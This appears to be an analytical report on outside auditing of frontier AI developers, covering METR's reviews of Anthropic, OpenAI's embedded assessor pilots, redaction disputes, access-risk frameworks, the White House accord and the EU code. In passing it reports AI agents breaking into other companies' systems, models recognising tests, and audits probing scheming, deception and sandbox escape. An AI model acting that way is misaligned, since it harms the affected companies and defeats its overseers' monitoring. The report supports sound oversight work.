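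| Safeguards against unknown misalignment present in all contexts | They are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Completeness | The list of threats is sufficient |
| Deliberate tampering | The risk that somebody trains a model to be misaligned is low |

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher.

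If only one part of such an argument holds, it supports a much weaker conclusion about risk. As a simplified example, suppose a catastrophe requires that a model be able to cause it, that the model be inclined to, and that safeguards fail, and that the developer puts the chance of each at 10%. If the three are independent, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. A reviewer who accepts only the figure for ability can be sure that the risk is at most 1 in 10. Her best guess may still be far lower, but she can't base it on the report. The three chances probably aren't independent, because a more capable model is also better at getting past safeguards.

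The reason for agreement also determines how long it lasts. Evidence that a model is too weak to do harm doesn't apply to a stronger successor, though a proven alignment method might still work on one. METR's agreement about the July models could therefore lapse with the next big improvement, even if Anthropic changed nothing else.

Withheld material also influenced the verdict. Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, which contained examples that the company had removed from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

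Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal report, under terms agreed before Anthropic announced wider access for outside evaluators. Anthropic could have cut any part of the review or vetoed all of it, but it cut nothing. After Anthropic commented, METR made only small changes that did not affect the conclusions.

The review covered one section of the risk report, and METR later reviewed a second, on automated research. The Next Web thinks the most serious disclosure was in neither section. For eleven months, Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off. Even two expert reviews can leave out a problem this serious when they cover only parts of a company. A security auditor would want to know why nobody had noticed for so long or, if somebody had, why the filters stayed off.

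### Eleven weeks on a single question

METR spent far more effort on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 person-weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the team saw employee surveys but didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

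The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty within one set of analysis choices. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

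METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's pace doubled, that means it would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes a very large difference to the company's research. If the pace rose only to 1.4 times, the figure without AI would be about 1.1, and the difference AI makes is moderate.

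AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the conditions on METR's estimate. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which usually have answers that are easy to check. A model may improve much more slowly at work whose results are hard to score.

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which used this deeper access to judge the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

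METR could also compare Anthropic's private and public statements, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close to two the company thought the factor was. Outsiders could not have learned this from the public report, which is a good argument for letting reviewers read internal drafts.

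### Evidence that readers can't check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for the November assessment. It told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that might help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

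| | Frontier Risk Report | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Four | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Main evidence | Internal models and their reasoning; non-public information | One internal report | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks |
| What the developer could block | Its own non-public information | Any part, or the whole review | Non-public information |
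| What METR says was cut | Some supporting details | Nothing | Most of the key evidence |

Anthropic cut nothing from the October review, even though it had the most power over that one, and cut a great deal from the November assessment, where it had less. So a short list of redactions may mean only that the reviewers had little worth redacting.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) in a personal capacity and published it before the November assessment. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" developers' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and no company's claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She argues that outside investigators should instead work like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and publishing as much of the evidence as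 they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they wouldn't have to rely on its judgment, and they could spot an evaluator that was too friendly to the company hosting it.

Her argument is persuasive for misalignment, which has no agreed methods of measurement, but less persuasive for ordinary security claims, such as those about who can copy the weights.

Cotra also wants developers to learn from one another through published evidence, which conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting it. Explaining how a developer monitors its agents can make competitors safer, but explaining how AI speeds up its research can make them faster, which may be dangerous in itself. This is a good reason for secrecy in the November assessment, although the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. A developer could compromise by letting a second team see the redacted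 evidence and publish whether it reached the same conclusion. Readers still couldn't check the evidence, but they would no longer depend on one group's reading of it. That would be especially useful here because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Whether companies act on the findings

A review does little good if the developer doesn't act on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looked for public signs that companies had responded to outside evaluations. The researchers extracted 1,120 findings from 449 reports published by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026.

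They then classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and credited the finding.

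The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% counts findings that drew no public response, and the share of problems that companies left unfixed may be much lower. Developers often have good reason to fix a weakness quietly, and a company that corrects a fault in its next model may not mention who found it. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%, and the reported figure would still have been 86%. Companies had also had less than four months to respond to the latest findings when the study came out in November.

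The researchers used developers' own frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard, so they may have excluded harms that those frameworks neglect. Their judgment of what was "proportionate" is also disputable. For example, Anthropic visibly responded to METR by planning corrections to its February risk report, but correcting a report does not add a safeguard.

Even so, the figure is evidence against relying on publicity alone to make developers fix weaknesses. If most fixes happen in private, customers can't tell a company that repairs its weaknesses from one that ignores them, so neither company gains much by doing better. The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems, checking the fixes and following up.

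A reviewer could agree to assess an AI developer only if the developer commits to submitting a plan for fixing the weaknesses it finds, as European banks do after a red-team test. The reviewer could then retest the serious weaknesses after six months and publish "fixed and retested" beside a finding without describing the repair. This would give the developer credit for fixes it hasn't made public without helping attackers.

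## Giving outsiders access: the embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

An embedded assessor works inside the developer, with access to internal systems or staff. By contrast, METR's October review of Anthropic relied almost entirely on a report that Anthropic had written itself. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to host embedded assessors, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. These agreements are better than OpenAI's earlier contracts, but they give much less access than its chief executive had promised.

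### The promises of September 2026

Anthropic was the first to pledge employee-level access for independent evaluators, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised these evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed the field by then.

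"Employee-like" access is a vague standard. A researcher can open files that an accountant can't, and a developer that followed RAND's benchmarks would give very few of its own employees access to the weights. But almost any employee can ask a colleague a question or read the company's internal messages, and whether outsiders should be able to do the same was soon disputed.

Until recently, outside testers often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that isn't enough. First, a model can do serious damage inside the company long before release. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested. The Hugging Face case supports the first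 two reasons. Testing a finished product could not have revealed that most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, or that OpenAI's staff let the run continue after an alert.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that embedding allows deeper access under stronger security controls. It recommends that developers start now with three subjects: monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions and security controls, and alignment. It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

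### What OpenAI wanted assessors to examine

On 22 September OpenAI published a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. It lists four areas for outside assessment and seven principles for the work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the first area as the company's safety cases. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception or getting around restrictions. The first two checks resemble the distinction financial auditors make between a control's design and its operation.

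OpenAI also wants assessors with grey-box access to test whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks and stop the model from giving people dangerous help with biology and cyberattacks. It wants authorised tests, under realistic conditions, of how agents deal with access controls and sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents.

The principles give a developer time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, and allow the developer to request redactions. A delay makes sense for a new jailbreak, which an attacker could use the same day, but is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a condition in a safety case, because an attacker could not use that finding.

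Safety cases are still at an early stage. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that it should have structured safety documents before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation. The first assessors may therefore spend much of their time on arguments that OpenAI considers unfinished.

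### The four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organisations on 16 November. The company presents the programme as a way to meet its commitments under a White House accord. The table summarises the assignments. In it, a "checkpoint" is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Assessor | Question | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, some researchers |
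| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | Model internals |
| METR | What misbehaviour did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss in its largest run of reinforcement learning? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks? | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, old transcripts, safety case documents |

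OpenAI picked all four, and said in its September document that it expects different assessors to take different parts according to their expertise. It already knew at least two of them well. METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work on whether OpenAI's training prevents scheming. Familiarity saves time, but it also gives an assessor a relationship to protect. The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat suggests that assessors are more truthful when the company doesn't choose them. Still, METR's report on Hugging Face was unflattering, so OpenAI didn't simply pick the most lenient assessors.

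Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If Goodfire works under OpenAI's control, its assessment is first-party in ISO's terms. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent check.

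METR seems to have the most freedom. OpenAI chose the training run, but within it METR decides what to prioritise, what to search for and which experiments to try. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement on an assessment of OpenAI's monitors. An earlier on-site review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, so it makes sense to test the monitors again.

None of the four assignments is about weight theft, and none focuses on internal agents' permissions, although GovAI listed those permissions among the three subjects to start with.

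### Scope, premises and disputes

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December. They can request more access during that time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This disclosure requirement is one of the best terms in the agreement, because a developer will probably refuse less often if its refusals are made public.

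The assessors work at OpenAI on company devices, which makes it harder for secrets to leak. But the owner of a computer can usually log what happens on it, so an assessor should assume that OpenAI could see which transcripts she opens and work out what she suspects. OpenAI also covers computing costs, but Transluce takes no payment.

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Its protocols also include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. If these cover recent jobs and job offers, they would fill the gap that Bak-Coleman found in the AEF-1 checklist, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions. A developer has good reason to run security checks on people who will read its unreleased models' reasoning. But it could use the same power to keep out a tough critic, so it would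 help if assessors also published how many people OpenAI had rejected and why.

Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so its members could notice if the public version was misleading, although they belong to the organisation whose secrets the redactions protect.

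### Redaction and publication

OpenAI has relaxed its restrictions on what assessors publish. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts at the time. Assessors had to submit their work for written approval before publishing anything, and both the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract were confidential. An assessor might therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers about an unreasonable restriction.

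Under the new agreement, Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request the redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo Research has similar terms, with the condition that OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors can tell readers how the redactions affected their conclusions.

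The condition in Apollo's terms may be hard to enforce, because an embedded assessor's most damaging findings will usually depend on non-public information. Suppose Apollo found that a training method had taught a model to hide its mistakes. OpenAI could fairly ask Apollo to remove the details of the method, and without them the finding might sound like an unsupported opinion. Apollo could say the missing details were important, but readers still couldn't judge them.

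Transluce accepted a much stricter limit on internal-only models, which outsiders know least about. It will test at least one, but it can't publish results about any of them. OpenAI has shown that it can allow publication, because in August METR was able to publish its findings about the internal-only model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could at least let Transluce publish its results about such a model if the model, or a close successor, goes on sale.

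### Anthropic's terms

METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research offers the closest comparison.

| Term | OpenAI's pilots | METR at Anthropic, August to October |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Transluce, six weeks; Apollo Research, six people for four months | The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks |
| Access | Selected models, training records and tests | Internal data and staff surveys, without unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models |
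| Contact with staff | Apollo Research may speak to pre-approved employees, and to others once OpenAI knows | About 15 interviews |
| Payment | None for Transluce; free computing | None; free tokens |
| What the developer can cut | Non-public information; for Transluce, also all results on internal-only models | Non-public information |
| What the assessor can say about cuts | How they affected the conclusions | That they exist, and whether the findings depended on them |

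The assessors at the two companies have similar formal publication rights, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. OpenAI's assessors have not yet published, so nobody knows yet how much OpenAI will redact.

Apollo's pilot is the largest. If all six people work full time, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, compared with METR's 28 at Anthropic. But METR spent its time on one question, whereas Apollo has four.

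METR began work at Anthropic in August, a month before the pledge, so these terms don't show whether Anthropic is keeping it. METR's new investigation of the four break-ins by Claude models will be a better test, because its findings could embarrass the company and Anthropic can't easily argue that an account of its own mistakes would help competitors build models faster.

### Talking to employees

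Critics of OpenAI's programme have focused on its limits on contact with staff. Apollo's assessors can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She added that none could read the company's Slack messages, which would show an outsider what staff discuss among themselves.

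Assessors can miss a serious fault if the developer chooses whom they may contact. In a hypothetical case, forty people worked on a training run, three of them know about a fault, and the developer approves eight contacts. If it picked the eight at random, the chance of leaving out all three would be (32 × 31 × 30) / (40 × 39 × 38), or about 50%. A developer that wanted to hide the fault could easily leave them all out. None of the three could tell the assessors confidentially, because the assessors would have to inform the developer first.

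OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but an assessor who has never heard of the three engineers wouldn't know to ask for them. OpenAI also said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Part of this rule is reasonable, because people misremember, and financial auditors don't accept an interview as sufficient evidence that a control works. But financial auditors can then check the records. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for three days in August, the monitor's logs would show whether that was true, but they might be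 outside Apollo's scope.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Before the programme began, OpenAI fired three safety employees, who later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors really have employee-level access, rather than being hired for a specific job. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise".

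Korbak knows from experience what outside investigators need, but may also have a grievance as a dismissed employee. The dismissals alone don't prove that OpenAI was backing away from outside scrutiny. The terms of access are better evidence. Transluce, which agreed to them and has no obvious reason to belittle its own project, says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Ahmad also claimed less for the programme than Altman had promised, saying that OpenAI was giving deep access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use.

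A dispute over Apollo's scope became public in early December. Apollo had planned to examine four claims, which it set out in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026):

- Training didn't give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's control.
- Demanding tests find no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried it while in use inside the company.
- Somebody would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

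Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, says OpenAI now treats the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

If Meinke is right, Apollo can say very little about three of the four claims and can only partly check the one about training. For example, if two of a model's ten training stages reward deception, an assessor who sees one stage, chosen at random, has an 80% chance of missing both.

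The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. OpenAI's announcement divided Apollo's work into two stages, and Apollo planned a separate report on training, so OpenAI may have been referring only to the first stage. But Meinke was describing the "full scope" of his own project, so he probably had both stages in mind. OpenAI and Apollo could clear this up by publishing the agreed scope.

Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. It was probably still right to accept them, because it remained free to describe the limits publicly and has now done so. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before the pilot, warned that such programmes "may not amount to much" if assessors lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a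 fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

### What each kind of access could leak

OpenAI has a legitimate reason for some of its caution, since anything an assessor can see could also reach a thief or a competitor. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) map these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They held three workshops and consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier developers. Google supported the project.

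One scale for assessors' access has three levels, AL1 to AL3 (unrelated to the AI Assurance Levels), which correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, with more background information at each level. AL2 includes raw reasoning and the results of a developer's own tests, so Transluce's access is mostly at that level. Apollo's access to training data could bring it closer to AL3.

Their access–risk matrix rates the severity of seven risks for each of six types of access. Somebody could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or bypass its safeguards. An assessor could also accidentally expose information, have a password stolen, or keep access after the work ends. The ratings are indicative expert judgments rather than measured frequencies, and are most useful for deciding which protections to consider first.

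The table below gives examples of the trade-off for some of these kinds of access. The pairings are not ratings from the matrix.

| Access | What an assessor could find out | What could go wrong | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs and reasoning | Whether the model plans to deceive | A competitor trains its own model on the reasoning | Keep transcripts on the developer's machines and limit exports |
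| Reading the internals | Whether the model recognises a test without writing it down | Somebody copies the weights | Run the analysis through an interface that never releases them |
| Changing the model | What it could do without safeguards | An unsafe or altered version gets into use | Work on a separate copy and delete it afterwards |
| Training data and test results | Whether training rewarded deception | Trade secrets leak | Open only the records for the run under assessment |
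| Tools and infrastructure | Whether an agent could escape its sandbox | A thief uses the assessor's login | Issue accounts that expire and log their use |

Hurel and colleagues divide protections into technical, procedural and contractual ones, and say whether the developer, the assessor or both should be responsible for them. The protections follow familiar security principles: give people only the access they need, set an end date for that access, and assume that somebody will eventually break in. OpenAI's on-site devices and staff screening fit these principles well.

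These principles justify controls on assessors, but they don't justify keeping their number very small. In the earlier example of theft through a researcher's account, a criminal group had about a 40% chance of compromising at least one of the 50 people who could reach the weights. Adding six assessors with the same access would raise that to about 43%. Most assessors don't need direct access to the weights, so the increase would usually be smaller. A developer worried about theft would reduce the risk far more by giving fewer of its own people access to the weights.

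Trade secrets are a better reason for caution. METR also works with Anthropic, Google and Meta, and its staff can't forget one company's training techniques when they start a project with another. Access to Slack is particularly awkward because one channel may contain a safety problem, a product plan and gossip about a colleague. RUSI's list of access types covers models, data and computing, but not interviews or internal messages, so it has no rating for the access that OpenAI's critics most want.

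The same principles still suggest a compromise. OpenAI could give assessors read-only access, on its own machines, to the channels about the training run they are examining, with no way to export messages. It could also let any employee speak to them in confidence about that run, since its staff already work under confidentiality rules and the assessors would still have to submit their report for redaction.

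## Who must be audited and who may audit: the White House accord, the EU code and US laws

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own outside assessors and negotiated the terms with them, but governments have begun to set expectations. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House they would bring in outside auditors. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers, but neither requires an outside audit.

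| Question | White House accord | EU code, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | The six companies that signed | Signatories with the most capable models | Large frontier developers |
| What must an outsider examine? | Whether the company's controls work | The risks of each model, with two exceptions | Nothing |
| Who picks the outsider? | The company | The company, though the Commission can also send its own experts | The company, if it wants one |
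| What qualifies the outsider? | Being "independent", which the accord doesn't define | Independence and suitable qualifications | No requirement |
| What follows a bad finding? | A board committee sees that the company fixes it | The company must reduce the risk; the Commission can order changes and impose fines | Nothing directly, but the state can fine a company for breaking its own published rules |

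### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI) has one page of text and one page of signatures. President Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

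Each company promises four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
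3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer, which covers how models behave, sets the subject matter for the other three. None of the four covers theft of the weights, so a company could satisfy them all even if hundreds of its researchers could copy the model, as at the invented developer that fell short of SL3.

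The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on deadlines with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

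The companies have to hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards are due, which is awkward because an auditor needs criteria. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would then have 31 days before the committee's deadline. Even the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues propose takes weeks to a few months, so the first committee meetings will probably deal more with plans than with findings.

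The White House's wording also differs from the accord's. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Under the accord, the company does the monitoring and the auditor checks whether it does so properly. If the auditor also did the monitoring, she would be reviewing her own work.

OpenAI may argue that it has already met the December deadline, since it presents its four embedded assessors as a way to fulfil the accord. The accord allows an "evaluator" instead of an auditor. But none of the four assignments focuses on the permissions of OpenAI's internal agents, and the accord was partly a response to agents that broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI would need somebody to examine those permissions as well.

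It is unclear what would happen if a company missed a deadline. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found that the White House had announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which might have been the natural agency to pursue a broken public promise because it can act against companies that mislead customers.

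### Internal audit, external audit and the board

The second and third layers both check whether the controls work, but they differ in what the checkers can see and whom they answer to. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as a permanent function that reports directly to the board and should have unrestricted access to the company's information. It has long been standard in listed companies and banks. Its staff can follow a control all year and know where to find the records, but the company pays their salaries. An external auditor has less time and usually less access, but can disagree with the company without risking a career there.

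OpenAI's June alert shows how the layers could work together. The first-layer control, a monitoring tool, worked, but the on-call staff let the run continue. An internal auditor who reviewed every alert from that quarter could have noticed the decision and asked who was allowed to make it. An external auditor could have checked that the list of alerts was complete and rechecked a sample. The committee could then have told executives to set a stopping rule.

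Direct access to the board matters most when executives would prefer not to hear about a problem. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in, while executives called for faster testing. Engineers who complain to executives depend on them to tell the board. An internal auditor can tell the board herself, but she is independent of the executives only if the board also decides whether she keeps her job. The accord has internal auditors report to the committee, but it doesn't stop a chief executive from dismissing them.

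Extra layers of review help only if each one checks independently. Suppose the team that runs the controls misses 20% of serious failures, the internal auditors miss 20% of those, and the external auditor misses 20% of what is left. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the external auditor only reads the internal auditors' files and agrees with them, the figure is 4%. Financial auditors may rely to some extent on internal auditors' work, which saves money, but an auditor of model weights should repeat the most important tests herself.

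Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff internal audit. An in-house team keeps secrets inside the company but may be too close to the people it audits. An outside firm is more independent, but the company has to show it sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed model, where a chief audit executive employed by the company brings in specialists and gives each only the access the job requires. That seems sensible for a frontier developer, which may need experts in different fields at different times, such as training clusters and bioweapon filters.

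The chief audit executive proposes an audit plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board approves it. The accord's biggest omission is theft of the weights, but a developer can easily correct this because its board can include that risk in the plan.

Nothing in the accord prevents a company from hiring the same firm to run its internal audit and then act as its external auditor, which would effectively leave it with three layers instead of four.

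### What makes an auditor independent

The accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai calls this kind of gap a loophole. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, published methods, and an independent review of their work. Her firm sells AI audits, but her description of the gap is correct and can be checked against the accord's single page.

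Eleven days before the companies signed, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed a letter containing a possible definition of independence, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, a frontier company may not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. No payment may depend on the findings, and the evaluator keeps full editorial control. The letter also calls for several evaluators per company, who should be free to say where they disagree with one another.

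Desai and the Forum would probably accept different auditors. METR has the technical skills, but an accountant might object to its staff's social ties with developers and the free computing it receives. A large accounting firm has formal independence rules and long experience checking records, but it would fail the Forum's test if it also did substantial consulting for the developer. Desai writes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. A developer could hire both and have each sign only the conclusions it is competent to reach. Accreditation of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose would help readers tell which conclusions each is qualified to reach.

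The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the insurer AIUC now combine the two kinds of expertise in one commercial product, which pairs SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1 certification. Accountants review controls for SOC 2, and AIUC-1 adds technical tests of AI agents. Desai reports that testers repeat these tests every quarter.

Quarterly testing helps considerably when products change quickly. Suppose a company puts a new model into its agent every 110 days and schedules tests independently of releases. Customers would be using a tested version only about 15% of the time with yearly tests, and about 59% of the time with a test every 91 days. Even the quarterly schedule would leave them using an untested version two days out of five, so a test at each release would be better.

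The joint offering addresses part of Desai's criticism, because accountants who issue SOC 2 reports must already follow professional rules on competence and independence. But it was designed for businesses that buy or sell agents, and it covers a developer's training cluster only if the developer includes that cluster in the SOC 2 report. A frontier developer that bought the package for its customer-facing agents could truthfully announce that it had an independent audit, while readers would still know very little about the security of its weights.

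### The EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models and their hardware. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. CSET describes the code of practice, published in July 2025, as a voluntary tool to help companies comply. Meta refused to sign it that month. Signing the code doesn't prove that a developer complies with the Act, and developers that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

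The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to the whole life of a model. It requires each signatory to write a framework that sets out which risks the company will accept and what it will do about the others. The company runs quick tests at set points during development and a full risk assessment before release. According to the law firm BCLP, it must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before the model goes on the market.

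At least once a year, and sooner if something important changes, the company reviews whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it, and it can do this review itself. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of adopting it, which is much more than the White House gets under the accord.

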